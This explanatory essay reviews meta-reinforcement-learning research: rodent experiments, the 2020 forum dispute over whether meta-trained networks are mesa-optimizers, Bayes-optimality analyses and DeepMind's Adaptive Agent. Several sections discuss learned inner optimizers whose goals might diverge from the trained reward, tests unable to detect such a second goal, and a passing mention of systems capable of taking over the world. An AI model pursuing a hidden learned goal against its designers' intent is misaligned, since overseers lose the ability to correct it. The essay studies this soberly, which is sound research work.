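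The experiment supports the idea of two learners at different speeds better than it supports the claim about dopamine, because the researchers blocked synaptic change and left dopamine alone. They also blocked only one type of synaptic change in one region, so other types or regions could have contributed to fast learning. The mice also behaved differently from the artificial networks trained on the same task. A reward stayed at its spout until a mouse collected it, so a neglected spout became more likely to hold one, as in the monkey task. The networks learned to exploit this by alternating between spouts, but the mice did not.

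Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, studied how prefrontal activity itself changes during training. Four rats foraged in a maze with three patches. Rewards in a patch became less likely while a rat stayed and recovered after it left. Early in training, receiving a reward and missing one shifted the rats' prefrontal activity in opposite directions. Later, both shifted it towards leaving the patch, as they should once a rat knows that staying uses up the rewards. Late in training, the activity also reset while the rats were travelling to a new patch, before they had seen any outcome there. The rats had changed how they updated their reward estimates as well as the estimates themselves. The researchers only recorded this activity and did not alter it, so the results are consistent with dopamine-driven training but don't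 test it.

### Scholl's post and Shah's objection

On 12 August 2020 Adam Scholl summarized the 2018 paper and an interview with Botvinick on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Scholl said he did not work in machine learning or safety research. In the interview Botvinick recalled that his group had started with one learning algorithm and seen another emerge that nobody had designed. Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization, with dopamine as the base optimizer and the prefrontal cortex as the mesa-optimizer. Because the three conditions are so general, he took the result as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce mesa-optimizers.

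Scholl was alarmed, but he also wondered why conflicts between people's inner learner and its trainer do not regularly kill them. A commenter replied that a brain region with goals of its own would not necessarily look broken, because almost any goal requires staying alive and competent. The conflict might show up only as people wanting many things that natural selection never favoured.

The site's moderators selected the post for wider promotion. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter, said it had been the most upvoted post ever on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site. He thought this reflected badly on the forum.

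Shah objected that the result follows from basic theory. Since a bandit player cannot see which arm is better, any policy that does well must depend on past rewards. If training works, the trained network will follow such a policy with its weights frozen. Shah compared it to a program that plays Pong and looks at the ball before moving its paddle. Nobody thinks a second learning algorithm has emerged in that program, even though its behaviour depends on what it sees.

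He then asked what people meant by the "likelihood" of mesa-optimization. If they meant that the network's weights encode a search algorithm, he thought the paper provided almost no evidence for it. If they meant that a trained policy can learn without gradient descent, he could not imagine an intelligent system produced by deep reinforcement learning that couldn't.

Evan Hubinger, who had led the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, agreed that the result was not new evidence and gave no information about the network's internal structure. He had upvoted the post anyway. His paper had named RL² as one of the closest existing examples of a mesa-optimizer. The two positions are compatible because a network that learns within a task is a natural place to look for an internal optimizer, but finding another such network does not show what is inside it.

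Shah won this part of the argument. The moderators withdrew their endorsement of the post, though they said they had not checked his reasoning in detail. One commenter had first called the result a big deal and evidence that mesa-optimization would be hard to avoid. After reading Shah, he decided the result was mainly evidence for people who had not understood the theory well enough to predict it.

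However, the theory only describes the best policy. Whether training finds that policy is an empirical question, and 36 runs on the Harlow task failed to find it. The 2016 experiments had already shown that training sometimes succeeds, so the 2018 paper added little on this point for readers who knew those experiments.

### What they meant by learning

Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "learning". Scholl asked why the DeepMind researchers, almost all of whom had published in machine learning, had been surprised by the result if it was elementary. He noted that the RL² researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI had also described a network that learns in its hidden activations. Shah replied that it was reasonable to say both that the network conditions on its observations and that training gave rise to a separate learning algorithm. He also accepted that, in one sense of "learning",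 the network learns through changes in its activations. After that, they no longer disagreed about what the network did on a bandit task.

The claim that performance keeps improving after the weights are frozen also caused confusion. It is true within a lifetime, since the network picks the better arm more often on its hundredth pull than on its first. But the hidden state resets when a new lifetime begins, so a frozen network that has played a thousand machines is no better at the next one than it was at the first. When Abram Demski repeated the claim in a later post, Shah said he was fairly confident it was false, then said he had misunderstood Demski's point and found it reasonable.

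Participants in the dispute disagreed about how broadly to use the term mesa-optimizer. Hubinger's definition requires internal search. Shah said he had never understood why people on the forum reserved the word for general learning algorithms, particularly ones that search. Demski, building on his earlier distinction between selection and control, separated mesa-searchers, which search through options, from mesa-controllers, which steer towards an outcome without searching. By these definitions, the network in the 2018 paper is at least a mesa-controller. The main factual question the dispute left open was whether the network's internal computation makes it a mesa-searcher.

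### Whether the network searched

Nevan Wichers argued that the network might have learned a simple heuristic, such as usually picking the image with the highest reward in the last ten steps and sometimes picking at random. Such a policy does not consider alternative plans or score anything against a goal. In the Harlow task, an even simpler rule gives perfect choices from the second round on, which is to keep choosing the first image if it was rewarded and otherwise switch to the other. To follow this rule, the network only needs to remember which image is good.

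Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, replied that researchers in the field had more than this in mind. Wichers's rule would need only one neuron to track the winning arm, and it would play bandits worse than the best policy. Branwen thinks these networks learn to approximate Bayesian inference, with activations that hold everything the past pulls reveal about the machine. The 2018 paper offers some support for this. When the two arms' payout probabilities always added up to 1, the network's activity after 100 pulls lay along a single curve, ordered by those probabilities. When the arms were independent, the pattern was more complex. The paper also reports units that tracked volatility, which hold more than a record of the last win.

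However, Branwen's point does not establish that the network searches, because a network can keep an accurate belief state and then apply a fixed rule to it, as with the stored three-entry table on the two-pull machine. Branwen and Wichers could therefore both be right.

Scholl defended his reading by citing the two-step task, in which the network acts like a learner that plans ahead, and a network that solved mazes. The two-step task is weak evidence for search because Wang and colleagues, who ruled out one simple model-free strategy in 2018, could not rule out a rule that merely tracks which final state is currently good. Solving a maze is not decisive either, since a network can learn to head for a remembered place.

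The most direct test of the question is in the paper's supplement. The researchers designed it because they knew the two-step task could not answer it. They gave a network of 128 units a map of 32 states, with two possible moves from each. The connections between states never changed, but the rewards were shuffled for each lifetime: one state was worth 5, ten were worth 1 and the other 21 were worth −1. The network received the new rewards as input, had five steps to "ponder" without moving, and then made five moves.

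There are about 1.4 billion ways to arrange these rewards, far more than the network saw in training, so it could not have stored an answer for each. It still came close to the best possible score on new arrangements. It beat an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward, which means it took account of the smaller rewards and penalties along the way. Its predictions of future reward became steadily more accurate during the pause, so it was evidently computing something about the new rewards before it acted. The researchers described this as "a sophisticated but idiosyncratic planning algorithm".

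The planning test is evidence for internal planning, so Shah's "close to no evidence" seems too strong for the paper as a whole. He had said that he only skimmed it and believed that it studied bandits, and his judgment was sound for the bandit tests. But the planning test does not show a mesa-optimizer. Five moves with two options each give only 32 possible sequences, and nobody showed whether the network compared them, worked backwards from the rewards or did something else. The network also received the rewards as input and did not have to discover them through trial and error, so the test does not show in-context reinforcement learning. The bandit tests do show it, but without clear planning. Neither set of tests gave any sign that the network pursued something other than the reward it had trained on.

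### Locating a task or learning it

Another commenter, Vaniver, distinguished locating a familiar task (task inference) from learning a new one. Demski developed this distinction in his follow-up post. He began by asking why readers saw mesa-optimization in a small reinforcement learning network but rarely in GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that year. GPT-3 also performs better after seeing examples of a task, with its weights unchanged.

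Demski rejected the idea that GPT-3 is different because predicting text sounds harmless while pursuing reward sounds like having goals. He saw no reason for a learner inside one system to be more goal-directed than a learner inside the other. He also doubted that GPT-3's lack of a recurrent memory mattered much, since it can recompute what it has learned from the preceding text at every step.

He took more seriously the possibility that both systems only have a very good model of their data, and he illustrated this with the weather. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a predictor learns this in training, and nobody would say it learns anything new when it later sees a rainy day. If rain tends to persist, one rainy day leads the predictor to forecast another, which begins to look like learning from a single example. If rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, the predictor's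 forecasts on rainy days keep improving as the streak goes on. Finally, the pattern itself might change, with rain alternating with sun in some periods and coming in long streaks in others. A predictor that handles all of this must adapt to many kinds of evidence, and starts to resemble a general learning algorithm.

No new agent appears inside the predictor at any point in this series. Demski thought that, at some level of complexity, one general way of adapting might be easier for training to produce than a store of every particular pattern, and that this might count as mesa-optimization. He called a system that really learns a mesa-learner. He said he had no idea whether the networks in the 2018 paper had learned to learn or had only acquired a good model of their tasks.

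Most of the paper's tests cannot answer this question because the bandits and the volatile odds came from the same families in training and testing. The networks handled new images and reward probabilities, but the underlying rules were familiar. On the Harlow task, for instance, the network had to find out which of two images was rewarded, and exactly one of them always was, as in training.

Demski first wrote that the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms was significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common in existing machine learning. After the discussion he called it only a small amount of evidence. But he kept his wider conclusion and expected problems with learned goals to be frequent, because he saw no reason why larger systems would not continue along the spectrum from simple conditioning to general learning. He had previously thought a general learner would appear rarely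 and suddenly. Shah accepted the spectrum and said he did not see how else one could think about it.

They had therefore come to agree on the evidence from the paper, and Demski's remaining worry rested on an argument about future systems. He thought one advantage of a gradual progression was that researchers might meet the problem in moderately capable systems and have time to work on it. Shah asked whether this meant that alignment problems would appear in real systems well before any system was powerful enough to take over the world. Other commenters then discussed whether researchers who saw such a problem would understand its cause or only patch the symptoms, but they did not settle the question.

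## Recurrent agents compared with exact Bayesian solutions

Branwen's view that these networks approximate Bayesian inference rests on a mathematical argument. In the DeepMind report *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2021, first version 2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues argued that training a network with memory on many tasks pushes it towards the Bayes-optimal agent for those tasks.

### How training on predictions produces Bayes' rule

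The argument is simplest for a network that only makes predictions. For every training sequence, a researcher draws a hidden task θ with probability P(θ), for example a coin with some bias, and then draws a sequence of observations x from that task. The network gives the sequence a probability π(x) and incurs a loss of −log π(x), which is large if it considered the sequence unlikely. The average loss over all tasks is

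∑θ P(θ) ∑ₓ P(x | θ) · (−log π(x)) = −∑ₓ P(x) log π(x)

where P(x) = ∑θ P(θ) P(x | θ) is how often the sequence occurs across all tasks together. The hidden task no longer appears on the right-hand side. By a standard result in information theory, the loss is lowest when π(x) = P(x). The network's forecast of the next observation must then be

π(next | past) = ∑θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

This is the Bayesian prediction. It averages the forecasts of all possible tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the past.

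Suppose a researcher flips 1,200 coins three times each, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On average, 400 of the coins start with two heads, and 300 of those land heads again. To keep its loss low, a network trained to predict the flips has to give heads a probability of 3/4 after two heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, by the formula used earlier for wins and losses on a bandit arm. The network only fits frequencies, but these match Bayes' rule because coins that favour heads are overrepresented among those that start with two heads.

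This is amortized inference, in which training does the computation for inference in advance. The trained network can then produce the Bayesian answer without working through the possible tasks.

The network also needs to remember only the counts of heads and tails, not the order of the flips. About 200 of the coins start with a head then a tail, and about 200 with a tail then a head. In each group, half of the coins land heads next. Ten flips can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 different pairs of counts. A diagram with a point for each pair of counts and an arrow for each flip forms a lattice, in which head-tail and tail-head lead to the same point.

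Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most. The plot closely resembled the lattice. But the loss does not penalize a network for storing head-tail and tail-head separately, as long as it makes the same prediction after both. The researchers warned that networks often store such equivalent sequences separately, and that training runs with different starting weights can produce different memory layouts.

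### From predictions to actions

If an expert can demonstrate the best action in every training task, a network can learn to predict the expert's action in the same way, and the resulting behavior is Thompson sampling.

There is no expert to copy for Bayes-optimal play, because the best action depends on how the agent will use what it learns. Ortega and colleagues therefore train the network to estimate, for each history and action, the total reward the agent can expect over the rest of its lifetime. Training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent just received plus the network's estimate for the next step.

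On the machine with a known arm A and an unknown arm B, with two pulls to make, the network's estimate of the value of starting with B moves towards 1.108, the value that Kaelbling's backward calculation gives. The network learns this estimate by averaging over many machines, without calculating any beliefs.

The estimate for the first pull is correct only if the agent plays the second pull well. So the recipe starts with random actions and slowly shifts towards those with the highest estimates. An agent that settles on A too early never collects the data about B, which is the failure Norman and Clune found.

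The argument applies to the network that minimizes the loss. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds this network. The network also needs enough memory to distinguish all histories that require different behaviour, and in the worst case the number of such histories grows exponentially with the length of the lifetime.

### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have known solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next draw from a distribution whose parameters it had to infer, such as a biased coin, a three-sided die or a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks per task.

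For the prediction tasks, the Bayesian agent updated a few numbers by a formula. For the bandits, it followed the Gittins index, which is exactly optimal only when play never ends. At the discount factor of 0.95 used here, rewards after the 20th pull carry 36% of the total weight in endless play, so the agent valued information slightly too highly for 20-pull games.

The researchers compared predictions by summing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one forecast is from another, over all 20 steps. For bandits they compared total rewards, because several policies can be optimal. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents on both measures, and in the examples shown they remained so for 30 steps. Networks that saw only the last few observations did much worse.

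Players can earn similar rewards while behaving differently, though. On the two-pull machine, a player who always pulls A earns less than the Bayes-optimal player by under 0.01, even though the Bayes-optimal player starts with a different arm.

The researchers also followed the networks during training. The theory implies that the Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed point, meaning that training no longer changes a network that has reached it. For each of the small tasks, ten networks with different starting points behaved differently early in training but all ended up close to the Bayesian policy. Different parts of the lifetime improved at different times. The researchers did not test the fixed point directly by starting a network at the solution and checking whether it stayed there.

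### Simulating one agent with the other

Mikulik and colleagues wanted to know whether the network and the Bayesian agent were also similar internally. They borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if there is a fixed translation of B's states into A's states such that, given the same inputs, both machines go through corresponding states and produce the same outputs. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

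For example, one machine counts heads and tails, and another stores the whole sequence. The counting machine can simulate the storing machine, because every sequence translates into a pair of counts. The reverse is impossible, because the counts "one head, one tail" would have to translate into both head-tail and tail-head.

Neural networks rarely match anything exactly, so the researchers measured how close each simulation came:

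1. They gave both agents the same history. For bandits, this history came from the trained network's own play.
2. They reduced the network's memory of 64 or 512 numbers to the two to four directions in which it varied most, matching the number of values the Bayesian agent stores.
3. They trained a small separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new lifetimes, they measured the error of the translated states (the state dissimilarity). They also inserted each translated state into the other agent and measured how much the output changed (the output dissimilarity).

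Both dissimilarities were almost negligible when the Bayesian agent simulated the network, but the output dissimilarity was sometimes substantial when the network simulated the Bayesian agent. The researchers suspect that the networks behave partly like the storing machine and keep separate states for histories that the Bayesian agent treats as the same.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The few directions kept in the second step captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memory, compared with 93% to 98% before training. On the bandits, untrained networks also often had state dissimilarity no higher than that of trained ones. A large random network tends to give each history a distinct memory state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. Low state dissimilarity therefore shows that the memory contains the information, which may be true without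 any learning. Output dissimilarity matters more because it measures whether the agent acts on that information.

### What a shared computational structure means

Mikulik and colleagues claim that the agents "share a similar computational structure", meaning that an observer can translate the network's memory into Bayesian beliefs and predict its behaviour from them. This claim is stronger than saying the agents earn equal reward, because it must hold at every step of every test history.

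The claim does not mean that the network stores the counts as separate numbers or applies Bayes' rule. In the later DeepMind paper *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out that such an agent acts as if it held beliefs about the task, but may or may not compute them internally.

Simulation also can't show whether an agent searches, because it compares only states and outputs, not the computation that turns a state into an output. The stored table and the planner on the two-pull machine could simulate each other perfectly, although only the planner searches. A perfect score in Mikulik and colleagues' comparison would therefore leave the question from the 2020 dispute open.

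### Recurrent memory as a belief state

In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) used the theory of hidden states to address the same question. They proposed that the recurrent part of an RL² agent estimates a belief state and that the final layer picks actions from it. To test this, they built a control agent, RL¹, whose memory they erased after every episode. From the second episode on, they told it which task it was in. They reasoned that if RL² did as well as RL¹, RL²'s memory must be carrying a belief about the task.

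The comparison used two environments with two tasks each. In one, only one of two arms gave a reward, and both agents guessed on the first of ten pulls and then chose correctly, for an average reward of 9.5. In the other, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor, and both agents went straight to it in the second episode.

The result fits the hypothesis but is only a weak test of it. In both environments, finding the reward identifies the task completely, so the belief state reduces to a single yes-or-no fact. A network that returned to the last rewarding place would do just as well. Alver and Precup wrote that the comparison let them "safely conclude" that the memory acts as a belief state, a claim that is too strong for tasks with so little uncertainty.

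Their view does explain some failures of RL², such as when rewards are so rare that the agent has little evidence for updating its belief. They also used it to explain the network's apparent planning on the two-step task, arguing that an accurate belief update requires a model of how the environment moves between states. But the odds in that task never changed, so a fixed update rule would be enough.

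### Good returns with untidy beliefs

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the simulation test to a wider range of tasks. In some bandits, the arms switch between good and bad states. In the Tiger task, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a penalty of 100). It can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, but the sound is only 70% or 80% reliable, depending on the version. In a harder variant, the tiger also has a 10% chance of changing doors at every step. The oracle bandit closely resembles Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, where one arm reveals which of the others gives the highest reward. In the last task, a cart has to find a hidden goal from noisy rewards.

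The researchers compared a plain RL² agent with one that had the same layers but trained its memory only to predict the next observation and reward. The second agent used the reward to train only the part that picks actions. This method is called predictive coding, after a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs.

Plain RL² came close to the best possible return in eight of the ten task settings. It fell short on the Tiger task with a moving tiger and 70% reliability, and on the oracle bandit, where it learned to pull the revealing arm first but did not consistently use what the arm revealed.

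The table shows state dissimilarities, multiplied by 100, for the narrow layer between the memory and the actions. "Network to Bayes" is the error in translating the network's states into Bayesian beliefs, and "Bayes to network" is the error in the other direction.

| Task | Network to Bayes: RL² | Network to Bayes: predictive agent | Bayes to network: RL² | Bayes to network: predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
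| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Switching bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, 80% reliable | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving tiger, 80% reliable | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

On the switching bandit and the two Tiger tasks, the belief state could be decoded from the RL² agent about as well as from the predictive agent, or better. Predicting the RL² agent's recurrent layer from the belief state gave a larger error, which means that the layer also held details that the belief state leaves out. RL² still earned near-optimal returns on these tasks, so an agent can perform very well while keeping this extra information, as Mikulik and colleagues had already found.

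In the oracle bandit, however, the layer lacked information the agent needed. The wider recurrent memory behind it had an error of only 0.51, so the answer was probably still in memory but did not reliably influence the actions.

The improvement was in the predictive agent's narrow layer. Its recurrent memory was no closer to a belief state than RL²'s on some tasks, and was further away on the two-armed bandit. Kuo and colleagues also tried training the predictive agent's memory with the reward, but this did not make its beliefs more accurate. They think a better representation helps an agent generalize. When they trained both agents on a moving tiger task with 70% reliability and tested them at 80%, the predictive agent's average return was −15.9 and RL²'s was −25.6.

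### Does a Bayesian agent have goals of its own?

The bandit results give some support to the view that a network approximating the Bayes-optimal policy has no goal beyond the return it was trained on. A network that sacrificed reward for something else would earn less reward than the Bayesian agent, and the trained networks did not. Their beliefs and the return are enough to explain their behaviour on these tasks.

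But the same policy can be Bayes-optimal for two different goals. In the mazes with only red doors, for example, a door-seeker and a red-seeker explore the same way and keep the same beliefs, so the simulation test would rate both as perfect matches for the Bayesian solution. The test compares agents only on histories like those the researchers sampled, and the theory does not constrain what a network does with histories that never occurred in training. Bandits are also poorly suited to revealing a second goal, because they offer little to pursue except the reward.

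The theory's guarantee also depends on the network reaching the optimum. Mikulik and colleagues call for more research on the suboptimal solutions that training may produce on complex tasks, where exact Bayesian agents are unavailable for comparison.

A network may learn to infer tasks that its designers did not choose. Ortega and colleagues describe how a network with limited memory can start meta-learning while it trains on a single unbroken stream of data. Because the network has finitely many memory states, at least one of them must keep recurring. Each return to that state works like the start of a new lifetime, and the environment's state at that moment acts as the hidden task. Ortega and colleagues warn that designers cannot easily control what such a network learns and note that AI safety researchers regard this as an open problem.

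The training environment can change an agent's apparent preferences even when the reward stays the same. A Bayes-optimal agent is risk-neutral, so it maximizes average return regardless of how much the return varies. It is also ambiguity-neutral, meaning it treats unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to depart from both kinds of neutrality by altering their experience.

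In their experiments on risk, agents chose between two urns of marbles. Green marbles paid 1, red ones cost 1 and white ones paid nothing. During training, the environment made outcomes more or less likely depending on how much the agent itself valued them:

ρ(outcome) ∝ T(outcome) · exp(β · V(outcome))

Here T is the true probability, V is the agent's estimate of the outcome's value, and β sets the strength and direction of the distortion. To a first approximation, the agent values an urn at its average payoff plus β times the payoff's variance. With β = −1, an urn with five green and five red marbles yields red about 88% of the time. In tests without the distortion, agents trained at β = −1 usually preferred an urn of white marbles to a mixed one, even though many mixed urns paid more on average. Agents trained with a positive β took more risks.

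To train agents to respond to ambiguity, the researchers first trained 20 separate agents on urns of red, green and white marbles. These agents tended to disagree when an urn contained a colour they had not seen. The researchers then trained another agent on urns that also contained blue marbles, giving it the average and spread of the 20 agents' estimates. They tested this agent on urns with yellow marbles, which none of the agents had seen. It tended to avoid these urns if blue marbles had lowered its reward in training, and to choose them if blue marbles had raised it.

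## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Bandits and urns are small enough for researchers to calculate the best policy and compare a network with it. In 2023 a DeepMind team trained an agent of the RL² type in a 3D game world where nobody can do that. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, report that their Adaptive Agent (AdA) learned new tasks there within a few minutes of play, about as quickly as people did, while its weights stayed fixed. (Their paper calls an episode a trial, and a lifetime an episode.)

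### Tasks made from rules

The game world, XLand 2.0, generates its tasks automatically. Each task combines a world, which sets the floor plan, the objects and the starting positions, with a game, which sets a goal for each player and the rules that objects obey. Some tasks have a second player. Objects come in four shapes (wall, cube, sphere and pyramid) and three colours. A goal is a condition such as "the player holds a black cube" or "the yellow sphere is near the purple pyramid". The agent earns reward only for frames in which its goal is met, so it earns more by reaching the goal early.

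The production rules turn objects into other objects. Each has a condition and a list of what appears when the condition holds:

near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube

Under one rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come within a metre of each other, and a purple cube and a new black cube take their place. A rule with an empty list of replacements just destroys the objects.

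To make a single-player task, the generator picks a random goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to get the objects it needs. It places the first rule's ingredients in the world along with up to ten irrelevant objects. Then it adds dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only useless ones. A player who triggers rules indiscriminately can make the task unsolvable until the next episode.

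Finally, the generator hides some of this information at random. It may hide an entire rule, so the player knows only that a rule exists. It may hide an object wherever it occurs in the rules. Or it may hide the relation, so the player knows which two objects matter but not whether they have to touch or just be in each other's line of sight. The player can fill these gaps only by experimenting.

The system can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. Bauer and colleagues combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games in advance to make a pool of 25 billion tasks.

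### One task over three episodes

The team also wrote tasks by hand for testing. In one of them, Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule turns the right pair of objects into a black cube, and the other destroys the wrong pair. Ledges that the player can drop from but not climb make the search harder.

Bauer and colleagues show AdA playing this task for three 20-second episodes. In the first, it combines the wrong pair and scores 0. The environment then resets, which returns every object to its starting place and turns AdA to face a random direction, but AdA keeps its memory. In the second episode, it finds the right pair and scores 13. In the third, it repeats the solution and scores 16 because it gets hold of the cube sooner.

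An easier version hides only the ingredients:

touch(?1, ?2) → black cube

touch(?3, ?2) → nothing

A number always stands for the same object. After one failed attempt, a player can work out that one of the two objects it just destroyed is also in the right pair. The hidden rules make this kind of inference useful, although a player could succeed by trying every pair in turn and remembering the results.

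### What the agent receives

AdA receives the following inputs at each step.

| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| Camera image | First-person view, 72 × 96 pixels |
| Hand | Whether it holds an object, how far away the object is and how hard it grips |
| Last action | The action it took in the previous step |
| Last reward | The reward from the previous step |
| Goal | The relation, whether the goal negates it, and the shape and colour of both objects |
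| Rules | Up to 16 production rules, with markers in place of the hidden parts |
| Episodes left | The exact number up to five, then only "more than five" |
| Time | Seconds left in this episode and until the last one begins, and the lengths of the next and last episodes |

The earlier RL² agents had to infer what the task rewarded from the rewards they received. AdA gets its goal as an input and only has to discover how to reach it, so its success is only limited evidence about goals formed in training.

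### Memory and the learning algorithm

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal activations from earlier steps and, at each new step, uses attention to retrieve the ones most relevant to the current situation. Episodes last 10 to 40 seconds and AdA acts 7.5 times a second, so the longest episodes have 300 steps. Each of the network's six layers stores activations from 300 steps. Because these activations already contain information from further back, the memory can in principle reach back 1,800 steps, which is four minutes of play or six of the longest episodes.

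The team compared this design with two others, all with 76 million parameters. A plain recurrent network, like the one in RL², failed to adapt in this world. When the team let the recurrent network attend to 64 of its stored activations, it achieved most of the transformer's performance.

The outer training uses an algorithm called Muesli. At each step, the network predicts the reward, the future return and its own action probabilities for the current step and the four that follow. The training then reduces three errors:

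reward: ∑ᵢ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²

value: ∑ᵢ (v̂ᵢ − Gᵢ)²

policy: ∑ᵢ KL(π*ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ),  i = 0, …, 4

Symbols with hats are predictions. Here r is the reward that actually followed, G is an estimate of the return from that point, and π* is the current policy shifted towards actions that did better than expected. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between forecasts that Mikulik and colleagues used.

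These predictions help with the outer training. When AdA plays, it picks actions directly from the policy output without running a search written by its designers, so any planning it does happens inside the network.

Each training lifetime has between one and six episodes, and the discounted return runs across all of them, as in RL².

### Choosing tasks of useful difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. The team tried two ways of picking better ones.

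The simpler method, no-op filtering, runs AdA and a policy that never acts on a candidate task for ten separate episodes each. It accepts the task if the inactive policy scores badly, AdA doesn't already score well too often, and AdA's results differ from the inactive policy's and vary between episodes.

The other method is prioritised level replay, or PLR. It keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest fitness, measured as the average size of the agent's reward prediction error. AdA trains on a task from the archive a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, PLR evaluates a new task, which replaces the lowest-scoring task in the archive if its fitness is higher.

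PLR counts only the errors in a lifetime's last episode. An exploring agent makes large errors even when it is playing well, but large errors at the end suggest that it hasn't mastered the task. The final episode's errors stand in for regret, which nobody can calculate here because the best possible play is unknown.

Both methods clearly beat random sampling, and PLR did better than no-op filtering, particularly when the agent had many episodes to adapt. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, for example with more rules, although neither method selects for complexity directly.

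### A smaller network as teacher

Before training AdA, the team trained a smaller network with 23 million parameters in its transformer (76 million in total). AdA then started from scratch. For its first 4 billion steps, an additional loss pulled its action probabilities towards those the smaller network would have produced after the same history, a technique called distillation. AdA still picked its own actions, so it received this guidance in the situations those actions had led to.

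A transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both trained without a teacher, but clearly better when both were trained by distillation from one. Distillation also helped when the student was the same size as its teacher. The student outperformed a network that had continued training, even with the teacher's experience counted in the student's total. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks form bad internal representations early in training and that a fresh start with a teacher avoids them. A second round of distillation brought a smaller gain.

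The single-player AdA had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in its transformer. After a week spent training the teacher, the agent trained for 100 billion steps over four weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips. By comparison, an episode on a new task lasted at most 300 steps. The agent was still improving when training ended.

### Improvement on new tasks

The main test used 1,000 generated tasks whose floor plans and combinations of goal and rules did not occur in training. To put the tasks on a common scale, the team fine-tuned a copy of AdA on them by updating its weights, then divided AdA's reward on each task by the copy's best reward on that task. A score of 1 means that AdA matched the fine-tuned copy, which may not have played as well as possible. The team ran lifetimes of different lengths and scored only the last episode of each.

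| | One episode | 13 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

The second row shows that AdA scored at least 0.04 on four fifths of the tasks in a single episode and at least 0.61 in the 13th. AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks in its first episode, so it had already learned a lot of skill in training. But it also improved with experience on more than 80% of the tasks. In a one-episode lifetime, it performed as well as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt did not reduce its performance there.

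AdA was told how many episodes it had left but did not seem to use this information. The number of episodes left can change the best first move, as it does on the two-armed machine. An agent that explored more at the start of a long lifetime should have scored lower at first, but AdA's score in the first of eight episodes was almost identical to its score when it had only one episode.

Bauer and colleagues offer two explanations. AdA's behaviour may be optimal for XLand, which is plausible for tasks with hidden rules, since an agent that never experiments in them often earns nothing, even in a single episode. Alternatively, the training may have discouraged exploration that sacrifices immediate reward, because it counted every reward and discounted later ones. Bauer and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, though the second resembles the failure that Norman and Clune later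 found in RL².

### The comparison with people

For the human comparison, 100 people played 30 hand-written tasks after practising on 23 others. Each person played a given task only once, in a lifetime of one, two, three, five or eight episodes, which gave about 19 results for each combination of task and lifetime length. Before each episode, players could read the goal and the visible rules for as long as they liked. They saw the world at 800 × 600 pixels, a much higher resolution than AdA's.

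The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with the number of episodes, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also rescaled each group's scores to its own range. AdA's rescaled curve was above the human one.

The result supports a claim about speed on a new task, measured in minutes of play. AdA and the players were not equally prepared, since AdA had 100 billion steps of practice in this world and the players had 23 tasks. The team also chose AdA's training settings using scores on hand-written tasks, which may have favoured it a little, although it never trained on those tasks.

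### Size, memory and variety

The team trained transformers with between 6 million and 265 million parameters for the same number of steps. Bigger networks scored higher, and the advantage was largest on hard tasks and in long lifetimes. The relationship between size and performance was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, as it is for language models.

This comparison doesn't account for the extra computation that larger networks need. With 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. When each network was given the same amount of computation, performance peaked at around 57 million transformer parameters and then fell. The researchers suspect that their code ran large transformers inefficiently during play. When they counted only the operations used to update the weights, bigger networks still did better,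 though by less.

Scores also kept rising as the team extended the memory from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though a whole lifetime of five episodes takes up at most 1,500 steps.

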